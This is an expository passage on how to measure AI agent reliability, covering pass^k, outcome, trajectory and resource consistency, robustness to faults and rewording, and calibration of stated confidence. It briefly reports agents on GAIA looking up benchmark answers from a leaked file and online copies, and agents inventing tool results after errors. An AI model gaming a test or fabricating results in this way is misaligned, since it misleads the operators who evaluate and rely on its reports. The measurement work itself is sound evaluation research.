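Pan and colleagues add two parts, which concern what people can do about an agent's mistakes. Recoverability is whether anyone can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Possible measures include the average times to detect and to repair a failure, and the share of attempted rollbacks that succeed. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain an agent over time. For instance, if a passenger asks the airline to delete her personal data, its staff need to be able to find and remove whatever the agent has stored about her in its memory.

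Pan and colleagues also make the original four parts stricter. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they want an agent's confidence to reflect both whether its reasoning is sound and whether its answer is right. They offer these as questions for evaluators and report no results for agents. Their case studies concern self-driving cars, a classifier and a simulation of errors in machine perception, so it is not yet known how well the two new parts can be measured in agents.

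The Princeton scheme has no metric for whether an agent undoes its own mistakes. The closest metric, fault robustness, covers only tool failures. Suppose the airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, notices and restores it. τ-bench compares only the final database with the expected one, so the run may count as a success, just like a run without any mistake. If the agent doesn't notice, the run counts as a failure, just like one in which the agent changed no bookings. The safety judge is instructed to note whether the agent recovered, but the scheme doesn't score recovery separately.

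Rabanser and colleagues leave rollback and recovery to future research. They exclude repair time from their scheme because they regard it as a property of the infrastructure. That is reasonable for the airline's backup system, which determines whether staff can restore a deleted booking. But whether the agent notices that it has cancelled the wrong booking, and tells someone, depends on its own behaviour.

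## Does an agent do the same thing when asked twice?

When an agent repeats a task under the same conditions, its runs may differ in whether they succeed, in the steps the agent takes and in what they cost.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

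$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

A tester works these out for each task and averages them over all tasks.

Pass@k suits a programmer, who can ask for several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is more useful to an airline, which can't pay the same refund three times and keep the best attempt. Rabanser and colleagues trace the use of pass^k for agents to τ-bench (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service.

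These measures distinguish the steady airline agent from the erratic one, even though both have 80% accuracy. The steady agent has $p = 1$ on 80 requests and $p = 0$ on the other 20, so it scores 0.8 on both measures for any $k$. The erratic agent has $p = 0.8$ on every request. In three runs of the same request, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$ and all three times with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$.

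The figure of 0.512 is the chance that three passengers with identical cases all get the right result. If the three passengers instead have different cases, picked at random, the chance that all three get the right result is about 0.51 with either agent.

A tester can estimate pass^k from a few runs by taking every possible set of k runs and finding the fraction in which all k succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to pick three runs, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.512 instead, and on average this method overestimates pass^3.

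Real agents fall somewhere between the two imaginary ones. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. The agent writes and runs code to find a plan, and a hidden checker tests whether the plan obeys all the constraints and is good enough. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted the whole set three times. It passed an average of 29 problems per run, but only 14 problems in all three runs and 47 in at least one.

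| | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| If the same 29 problems had succeeded in every run | 27% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 13% |
| If every problem had had the same 27% chance | 61% | 2% |

The contrast was greatest on the 34 hardest problems, where the agent solved 11 at least once but only one in all three runs.

Li and colleagues describe the variation between runs as modest because the overall pass rates changed little. The largest standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points, on the easy problems. But the agent gave mixed results on 33 problems, nearly a third of the set, and the overall rates stayed steady because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Li and colleagues also chose one of the three runs because it most closely resembled their main results, which may have made the runs look more alike than they usually are.

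### Outcome consistency and its corrected formula

Pass^k goes down when an agent becomes less accurate as well as when it becomes less steady. Outcome consistency is meant to capture steadiness alone. Pass/fail results with success rate $p$ have a variance of $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of one quarter when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

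$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = (2p-1)^2$$

This formula produces the scores of 1 for the steady airline agent and $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ for the erratic one.

The preprint that Rabanser and colleagues released in February 2026 had a different formula, which turned out to be wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online record of their results, explains the mistake. They had used the "unbiased" estimate of variance, which divides by $K - 1$ instead of the number of runs $K$ in order to estimate the variance of a larger population from a small sample. They then divided this estimate by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. For pass/fail data, the unbiased variance is

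$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

so whenever a task had mixed results, the ratio came to $K/(K-1)$, or 1.25 with five runs. Subtracting 1.25 from 1 gave a negative score, which the software replaced with zero. A request that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three. The formula had become, in effect, the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the error.

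Princeton University describes the correction as a switch to the ordinary variance of the observed runs, but the corrected formula also divides by a fixed maximum of one quarter. Without that fixed divisor, the ratio would have been exactly 1 for every mixed task, and all of them would still have scored zero.

The correction supersedes the preprint's figures for outcome consistency, which ranged from 30% to 75%. Comparing them with the newer scores would also be misleading because the Princeton group repaired its test of general assistant tasks, GAIA. Before the repair, agents could access a file that contained the answers, and in many cases they looked the answers up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing.

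### What five runs can show

The corrected formula still scores agents slightly too high when the number of runs is small. An agent with an even chance of success on a task should score zero, but five runs cannot split evenly. The closest split, three to two, scores 0.04, and sometimes all five runs will agree by chance and score 1.

The size of the bias follows from the rule that the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The quantity here is $2\hat p - 1$. Its average is $2p - 1$ and its variance is $4p(1-p)/K$, so the expected score is

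$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

For the task with an even chance, this is 0.2 with five runs. The erratic airline agent would score about 0.49 on average with five runs, well above its true value of 0.36, and 0.42 with ten.

Researchers at Princeton University defend using the ordinary variance because they think the score should describe the runs that took place. That is reasonable for recording an experiment, but an airline wants to know how consistently the agent will handle next week's requests. The airline can remove the bias from an average score $s$ by calculating $(Ks - 1)/(K - 1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. This adjustment also matters when comparing studies with different numbers of runs, because the ordinary variance inflates scores more with three runs than with five.

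The corrected scores for the 15 Princeton agents range from 0.55 to 0.87, or from about 0.44 to 0.84 after removing the bias. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, therefore gave mixed results on between 47% and 70% of tasks, and the most consistent, at 0.87, on between 14% and 20%.

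Three of the agents had accuracies of 49.9%, 50.3% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency was 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73 respectively. A developer who saw only their success rates might regard them as interchangeable, though they differ in the same way as the steady and erratic airline agents, to a lesser degree.

On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency typically rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. This was unexpected because an agent should nearly always solve easy tasks and nearly always fail hard ones, which would make it least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty.

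### Consistent failure, and differences that pass/fail scores miss

A weak agent can score well on consistency because failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents, with a success rate of 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. The missing spreadsheet component would have had the same effect, since an agent that fails every spreadsheet task in every run gets a perfect consistency score on those tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the planning problems give an outcome consistency of 0.73. Its three runs agreed on 74 problems, but on 60 of those all three runs failed. Pass^k is useful alongside outcome consistency because it gives no credit for repeated failure.

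The measure also ignores differences between failures. New York City's business chatbot, one of the failures that Rabanser and colleagues link to outcome consistency, gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. If a grader marked all ten answers as failures, the chatbot would still score 1.

The same blind spot appears on long tasks, where most runs fail but some get much further than others. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office workflows in real business software, which the agents operated through a web browser. A run counts as a full success only if it passes every checkpoint in the task, and the best models did so on 3.8% of tasks. Runs also earn partial credit, which varied greatly on some tasks.

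One task involved handling a staff grievance across several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted it three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 points out of 28. On an expense claim, several models made three attempts each and earned these shares of the available credit:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 10% | 70% |
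| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 80% | 70% | 10% |

Doubao seems to have had the same weakness each time, while Qwen came close to finishing twice and barely started once. None of these runs fully succeeded, so a pass/fail measure would rate all three models as perfectly consistent. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such swings are. Broader evidence comes from four models that attempted the benchmark three times. Taking the best of the three attempts at each task raised the average partial score by about 8 percentage points over a single attempt. Shi and colleagues call this measure pass@3 as well, although it averages partial scores and is not a chance of success.

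### Whether the agent takes the same steps

An agent can succeed at the same task twice by taking different actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure this trajectory consistency in two ways, both by comparing the actions in each pair of runs.

- **By distribution.** This measure looks at how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions, which is zero when they are identical.
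- **By sequence.** This measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list.

Both are subtracted from 1, so identical runs score 1. Suppose the airline's agent looks up a booking, checks the fare rules, issues a refund and writes to the passenger. In a second run, it checks the rules before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one list into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so the second score is 0.5.

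The order of an agent's steps can matter even when the result is correct. In one of the Princeton examples, an agent that processes purchases sometimes charges the customer's card before it checks the stock and sometimes afterwards. If the run stops after the first step, charging first leaves the customer having paid for an item that may be out of stock, while checking first does no harm. Varying the order also makes it harder for an auditor to check that the agent followed procedure.

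The 15 agents score between 0.77 and 0.90 for consistency in their mix of actions and between 0.58 and 0.78 for consistency in the order. Princeton University calls this a "what but not when" pattern and concludes that agents need more stable planning. Some of the gap is built into the formulas. Runs with the same order must also have the same mix, but not vice versa, and the order score can never be higher than the mix score. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it ranges from 0.09 to 0.19.

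Neither measure covers what the agent passes to its tools. An agent that issues a refund in every run gets a perfect score for that step even if the amount changes each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separated the choice of tool from its arguments, the details the agent fills in, such as a name, a date or an amount. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, 1,140 runs in all. The tasks included emailing a colleague, finding a free slot in a calendar and adding up the value of stock.

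The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on the same kind of edit-distance score that the Princeton group uses. The arguments passed to those tools were less stable, at 0.69. The agents' closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a developer who tests an agent by comparing its final text with a stored copy will get frequent false alarms.

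The score for arguments divides the number of details that two calls share by the number of distinct details across both. If two refund calls agree on the booking and the amount but word the reason differently, they share two details out of four and score 0.5. The score is strict, so even a change from "Alice" to "alice" counts as a difference. When two runs call different tools at the same step, their arguments usually score zero, so the score also reflects some of the variation in tool choice.

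Yagubyan found that runs with varying tool choices failed more often, but found no significant link between varying arguments and failure, and concluded that variation in arguments is "benign". That was probably true for these tasks, where much of the variation was in search terms, date formats and the wording of emails. It would be risky to assume the same of refunds, because the amount of a refund is an argument, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation among the Princeton agents on τ-bench.

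Vague instructions made agents less consistent. On requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on more precise tasks. On a common statistical scale, vagueness and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments. The model mattered more for the choice of tools. Llama 3.3 70B used 3.3 different sequences per task over ten runs, while GPT-4.1 used 1.6. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify their instructions before they switch models, because vagueness appeared to have a much larger effect than the model, but that comparison uses two different scales. Clearer instructions are still easy to try, though the study does not show that they matter more than the model.

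### Whether the cost stays the same

To measure resource consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take each resource, such as money or time, and divide its standard deviation across runs by its average, which gives the coefficient of variation. They average this over the types of resource and convert it to a score:

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\overline{\text{CV}}}$$

An agent whose costs never change scores 1. The 15 agents score between 0.68 and 0.81, which means their costs typically vary by about 20% to 40% around the average. A company could budget for that over thousands of requests, because high and low costs would tend to balance out, but individual runs are harder to plan for. In a Princeton example, a data-analysis agent makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request, using fifty times as much text. A run like the second could hit a spending limit or keep a customer waiting.

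Most models' costs were less predictable on the harder GAIA tasks. Google's Gemini models and many of Anthropic's Claude models took many more actions on those tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as trying harder.

### Why identical requests give different results

Part of the variation comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Yagubyan kept it at 1.0, a common default, to test agents as companies usually deploy them. The Princeton agents varied even when it was set to zero.

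The remaining variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every word. The provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can change how the hardware divides up the work, and therefore the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

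With an agent, a difference in the text can also change later steps. A slightly different search query brings back different pages, and the agent then plans its next step from different information. The agent's environment can vary too. GAIA tasks send agents to live websites, which can change between runs. On τ-bench, a second language model simulates the customer, so the agent may not receive exactly the same messages twice.

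Some experiments control these outside influences better than others. Yagubyan used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. Shi and colleagues reset their business software to the same state before each run and conclude that the environment cannot explain the differences between scores. This conclusion is a little too strong, because they note elsewhere that the software sometimes processes changes late or shows outdated pages, so two runs that start from the same state could have different delays.

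Their account of how small differences grow is more persuasive. On a long workflow, an agent has to decide which application to open first, what an ambiguous form field means and whether to retry a failed step. A run that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish, while another that happens to avoid the form can carry on. Yagubyan found that 60% of differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, and suggests that operators could catch most of them by watching only those steps. But even the hard tasks in that study took only about three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the work, and the result is little evidence of where long runs diverge.

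### When variety is useful

Variety also helps in work other than creative writing. An agent that always followed the same steps might get stuck at an obstacle that another route would avoid. Rabanser and colleagues leave operators free to drop any measure that conflicts with the operators' goals. They also note that consistency may conflict with training, because a model may need to try unusual approaches to discover better ones. Larger models are sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, and the researchers think this may be because larger models have more approaches to choose from.

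Variety is easier to justify in an agent's steps or wording than in its outcomes. A brainstorming tool can produce new ideas in every run and still succeed every time, if success means that the ideas are usable. It would score 1 for outcome consistency but low on measures of how closely its runs repeat each other. Few people would want a tool that produces good ideas in some runs and nonsense in others.

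Like the erratic airline agent, an agent whose outcomes vary may succeed on another attempt, which is useful if someone can check the results. For the planning problems, a program can test whether a delivery schedule breaks any constraints, though judging whether a better schedule exists is harder. With a perfect checker, a company could run DeepSeek V4 Pro three times and have an acceptable plan for 44% of the problems, compared with 27% from a single run. If the agent had solved the same 29 problems every time, the extra runs would have added nothing. Even without a checker, an operator can treat disagreement between runs as a sign that a result needs a closer look. In both cases the company pays for three runs and has to keep the agent from acting on any plan until all three have finished.

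## Does performance survive changes in wording, tools and data formats?

Even an agent that handles the same request the same way every time lacks robustness if it fails when the wording, tools or data formats change.

### Three kinds of change

Tool faults are failures of the software an agent relies on, such as a search that times out or a database that returns half a record. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a research assistant whose search tool returns a "service unavailable" error. A robust agent waits and tries again, switches to another search engine if necessary, and notes in its report that a source is missing. A brittle agent may take the error to mean there are no results, or invent some.

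Environment changes alter the form of what tools accept or return, but the tools still work. For example, a flight database may start listing the carrier before the departure time, or write 2025-01-15 as Jan 15, 2025. The information is the same, so an agent that reads the labels should still find what it needs, but one that expects the departure time to come first may read the wrong field.

Rewording changes only the request, not the tools or data formats. In a Princeton example, one passenger asks to fly to NYC on Friday morning, and another asks to fly to New York City on "Friday AM". The agent books the first flight correctly but searches the wrong date for the second.

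### What the ratio shows and hides

The Princeton metric is the same for all three:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the change}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An airline agent that normally completes 80 of 100 requests, but only 72 when passengers write in a hurry, scores 72/80 = 0.9.

The ratio compares only total successes, so it can miss changes in which requests succeed. If hurried wording made the agent fail 20 requests that it used to complete, and complete the 20 that it used to fail, the ratio would still be 1, although 40 passengers would get a different result. A tester could detect these changes by comparing results request by request. If the agent is erratic, the tester would also need to know how many results change between two ordinary runs.

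The score is capped at 1, so it ignores gains. If a change raised the agent's total from 80 successes to 88, the ratio would be 1.1 but the score would be 1. The cap also biases scores slightly downwards. Suppose a change has no real effect, but the agent's total moves from 80 to either 76 or 84 by chance. The agent scores 0.95 in the first case and 1 in the second, so on average it looks a little fragile.

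### What the Princeton group found

The current scores on Princeton University's tracker cover 15 agents across GAIA and τ-bench.

| Change | Lowest score | Median | Highest | Agents scoring 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 |

The median agent loses none of its accuracy to tool faults, 4% to environment changes such as altered data formats, and 13% to reworded requests. Princeton University researchers find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical failures better than a casually worded request, and they call rewording the key differentiator between models. However, the scores for all three changes cover almost equally wide ranges, because a few agents also do badly with tool faults and environment changes. Rewording stands out mainly because it affects the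 best agents too. The four most accurate agents score only 0.84 to 0.90 on rewording, but at least 0.95 on the other two metrics.

How much performance drops depends on the task. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lose little when the wording changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and the newer GPT-5.5 kept all of it, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Models generally lose more to changes in wording than to changes in their environment, but GPT-5.5 lost more to environment changes, keeping 92% of its accuracy.

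On GAIA, several models lost much more to rewording. The top-ranked agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scores 0.91 for overall robustness, 0.99 for faults and 0.98 for environment changes, so its score for rewording must be about 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage a misreading can do. An agent on the open web may run a different search and base every later step on what it finds.

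Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote them under instructions to preserve all the information, but the only checks the Princeton group describes remove stray formatting and very short outputs. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent a step, and asks only for "recent" census data. That version may well be easier, but a paraphrase that lost a detail could make the expected answer wrong, and GAIA accepts only one answer.

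The early descriptions of these findings were stronger than the final results. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that performance "drops substantially" when the wording changes, and Princeton University's response to the government request for information describes agents that "break under minor input variations". These descriptions fit some models on GAIA, but not most leading models on τ-bench. A 13% loss still matters to an operator, because an agent that normally completes 80 out of 100 requests would complete about 70, increasing its failures by about half.

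### A smaller experiment with harder wording

Gupta's ReliabilityBench covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its lighter changes to requests swap synonyms, alter the order and rewrite dates. The stronger ones add irrelevant details and have the user correct the request partway through. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the stronger changes, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. Gemini would score 0.91 on the Princeton metric. GPT-4o, the other model tested, dropped by about 6 points.

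The study comprises 1,280 runs (Gupta calls them episodes), but individual results rest on far fewer. The drop for Gemini amounts to 14 extra failures in 160 runs. Each of the 20 tasks was run eight times in that set, so two tasks that failed every time would be enough to cause the drop.

Gupta also tested one kind of fault at a time. Rate limits, where a service refuses requests because they arrive too quickly, caused the most failures. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits, compared with 97.5% when tools returned incomplete data and 98.75% when tools timed out. With 80 runs for each fault, rate limits caused only four more failures than timeouts. Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon the task after a rate limit instead of waiting and trying again. If that is the cause, a developer can program the scaffold to wait and retry.

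With all the faults mixed together, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs. This is almost exactly the average of the other three figures, so it is not evidence for Gupta's suggestion that varied faults may help agents adapt.

The study compared ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta infers from this that reflection may make faults worse, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) offers some support for a weaker claim, that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable.

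Testing two models can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is or what causes it. The overall success rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by only three runs in 480, and even a large difference would have had many possible explanations, because the models differ in developer, training and price. Gupta concludes that GPT-4o costs 82 times as much for no gain in reliability, which may be true of these 20 tasks but is weak evidence about other work or newer models.

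### Robust agents or mild tests?

In February, Rabanser and colleagues described two of their twelve metrics as tentatively solved, presumably those for faults and environment changes. This may be premature, because both tests are mild.

The software that injects the faults also retries the disrupted calls, so if it ran as printed, only about 2% of tool calls would return a fault to the agent. In a run with ten calls, an agent would have about an 81% chance of encountering no faults, so one that failed whenever it encountered a fault would still score about 0.81. In addition, 90% of the injected faults are explicit failures, which signal an error to the agent.

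The environment test is also mild, because on τ-bench the agent receives tool definitions that already contain the new names and only has to follow accurate instructions. Rabanser and colleagues designed a severe version, which shortens "flight_number" to "flt_no" and rearranges how records are nested, but they used the medium one. They acknowledge that their tests leave out database migrations, new versions of software interfaces and changing document layouts. Gupta's tests include out-of-date data and altered response formats, but only as isolated events, whereas a software update alters every response from then on.

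Harsher tests from 2026 produce lower scores. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) disrupted tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of about 0.40. The larger of the two models tested (120 billion parameters) kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one (20 billion).

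These results contradict the idea that agents in general handle tool faults well, but they don't directly contradict the Princeton scores. Most of the faults were permanent, so retrying would not help. If the only tool that can issue refunds has stopped working, the best even a perfect agent can do is report the problem, and a score based on completed work may give little credit for that. Iannillo and Owotogbe also tested only two models, both from the open gpt-oss family.

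*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests how agents perform when tools change after deployment. It renames parameters, adds irrelevant tools to the list and, unlike the Princeton airline test, leaves outdated examples in the tool descriptions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, achieved accuracies of 0.717 and 0.580 on two sets of tests. A program that repairs faulty tool calls raised these to 0.813 and 0.805. If the program only corrected errors caused by the changes, the model's robustness was at most 0.88 on the first set and 0.72 on the second. The result is a reason for caution with small models and provides little evidence about the largest ones, but it suggests that operators can fix part of the problem outside the model.

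*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) also uses a strict design. It renames the actions available to an agent and rejects the old names, so an agent that memorised them in training can't rely on them. Several reviewers check that each new name makes the task neither easier nor harder. The Princeton paraphrases would have benefited from the same check.

### Errors that look like valid data

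An agent can see that a tool has timed out, but it gets no sign of an error when a booking database returns last week's fare in the usual format. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents by recording the replies from their tools and then rerunning the agents with one reply altered. Its 12 types of fault include timeouts and outdated values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong value. Crashes were less common.

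*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents sometimes invented results even after seeing an error message, and they had no warning to react to when a result was silently cut short. Only a tenth of the Princeton faults are incomplete, malformed or empty replies, and none replaces a correct value with a believable wrong one. An agent could therefore score almost perfectly on these faults and still be seriously weak at handling incomplete or plausible but wrong data.

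A failure is not always the agent's fault, though. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the correct value before the agent acts on the wrong one, only afterwards, or not at all. If the airline's agent sees only an outdated fare, it cannot work out the right refund. If it then opens a receipt with a different amount and ignores the discrepancy, it has made a mistake. A fair test needs to record which of these happened. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) at least separates detectable faults, which it injects at up to half of all tool steps, from plausible wrong outputs, which it tests in a separate experiment.

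### Benchmarks that change

Rabanser and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks can't measure robustness properly, and propose benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks. An airline benchmark could store a template for a refund request and fill in a new passenger, fare and date each time. A program would calculate the correct refund from the fare rules, so nobody would have to write the answers. The same program could rename fields, reorder replies, introduce a new version of the booking system or set how often tools fail. New tasks would also make it harder for agents to look up the answers online, as some did on GAIA.

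The second part of the proposal is to rerun the tests at regular intervals. An agent that passed in January may fail in June because the provider has updated the model or a website has changed its layout. Some researchers have started on the first part. *Accepted but Wrong* describes benchmarks that add, rename and remove tools and measure how far the success rate falls.

Generated tasks work best where a program can calculate the answer. A program can calculate a refund, but it is harder to calculate answers to GAIA's questions about the live web, where the facts may change. Generated tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent scored 80% in January and 74% on new tasks in June, the agent might have become worse or the tasks harder. Testers could tell which happened by keeping some of the January tasks private and running them again in June.

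A template can produce only the kinds of change its designers thought of. An agent that copes with every renamed field in a simulated airline might struggle at a real one that sorts fares by different rules and keeps many exceptions in staff emails, and only testing it there would show whether it does.

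## Can an agent tell when it is likely to fail?

An operator can tolerate a fair number of failures if the agent flags them in advance. Suppose the airline's agent would complete 80 of 100 refund requests correctly, and it marks 25 as doubtful, including all 20 it would get wrong. The airline can let the other 75 go through and have staff handle the 25, instead of checking all 100.

Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot gave no sign of doubt and had no way to pass the question to someone who knew the policy. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages.

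### Three ways to score stated confidence

For each run $i$, the agent states a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The result $y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

To score calibration, a tester sorts the $N$ runs into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ runs, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence $\bar c_b$ and the share of runs that succeeded, $\bar y_b$. Fuller bins count for more:

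$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

Discrimination looks only at the order of the numbers. It considers every possible pair of one success and one failure:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the success has the higher confidence}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ties normally count as half, so an agent whose confidence has nothing to do with its results scores 0.5.

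The Brier score uses the average squared gap between confidence and result:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

An agent gets the best expected Brier score by stating its actual estimate of its chance of success. If it estimates that chance at 0.7 and states a confidence of $c$, its expected squared error is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$, which is lowest at $c = 0.7$.

An example adapted from Rabanser and colleagues shows how the three can give different results. Two agents each complete 70 of 100 requests. Agent A states 70% confidence every time, while Agent B states 95% on the requests it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong.

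| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A's confidence matches its success rate exactly. Agent B's confidence is 5 points too low on its successes and 30 points too high on its failures, an average gap of $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.125$. Yet Agent A's confidence cannot be used to separate successes from failures, because any cut-off lets through either all 100 requests or none. For Agent B, any cut-off between 30% and 95% separates them perfectly. Agent B also has the better Brier score, with an average squared error of about 0.03, against $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ for Agent A.

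Poor calibration is also easier to repair. The airline could learn from its records that Agent B fails when it reports 30% confidence and succeeds when it reports 95%, and relabel the numbers accordingly. Relabelling wouldn't help Agent A, because its confidence scores don't separate its successes from its failures.

Some decisions need calibrated numbers, though. If a check costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $100 on average, staff should check whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5%. The airline can't apply that rule until it knows which stated confidence corresponds to a 95% success rate.

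### Calibration has improved more than discrimination

On Princeton University's tracker, the 15 agents score between 0.36 and 0.93 for calibration and between 0.54 and 0.75 for discrimination. The median discrimination score is 0.65, which means that, given one success and one failure, the typical agent assigns higher confidence to the success about two times in three. Random guessing would do so half the time. The most accurate agent, which completes 80.0% of tasks, ties for the lowest discrimination score, at 0.54.

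Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, and suggest that training has become better at reducing overconfidence. As with the Brier score, part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from roughly 17% to 80%. An agent that always stated 85% confidence would score 0.32 for calibration at the low end of that range and 0.95 at the high end, even though it was no better at telling which tasks it would fail.

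Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's replies on τ-bench may help the agent tell whether it has succeeded, while the open web offers fewer such clues.

Agents don't clearly judge themselves better on τ-bench than on GAIA, and all of them are severely overconfident on τ-bench. For most models, accepting only the more confident τ-bench runs raises accuracy no more than picking runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 do modestly better. On GAIA, most models get at least a modest benefit. The τ-bench discrimination scores are also less certain, because an agent with fairly consistent results that completes 80% of the 26 tasks will fail on only about five, and its score depends on how confident it is on those few.

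For 12 of the 15 agents, an operator who knew the agent's average success rate would make better predictions from that rate than from the agent's stated confidence, at least until someone recalibrated the confidence. An agent with success rate $p$ that stated $p$ on every task would get a Brier score of $1 - p(1-p)$, and only three agents score higher than that. The most accurate agent would score 0.84 by this method but actually scores 0.81.

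If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and confidently will seem overconfident. When the Princeton group removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability.

### Asking before, during and after the task

The Princeton group asked the agent how confident it was only after it had finished, so the group did not test whether the agent could have recognised an unsuitable task at the start, would notice trouble in time to stop, or would act on its doubts.

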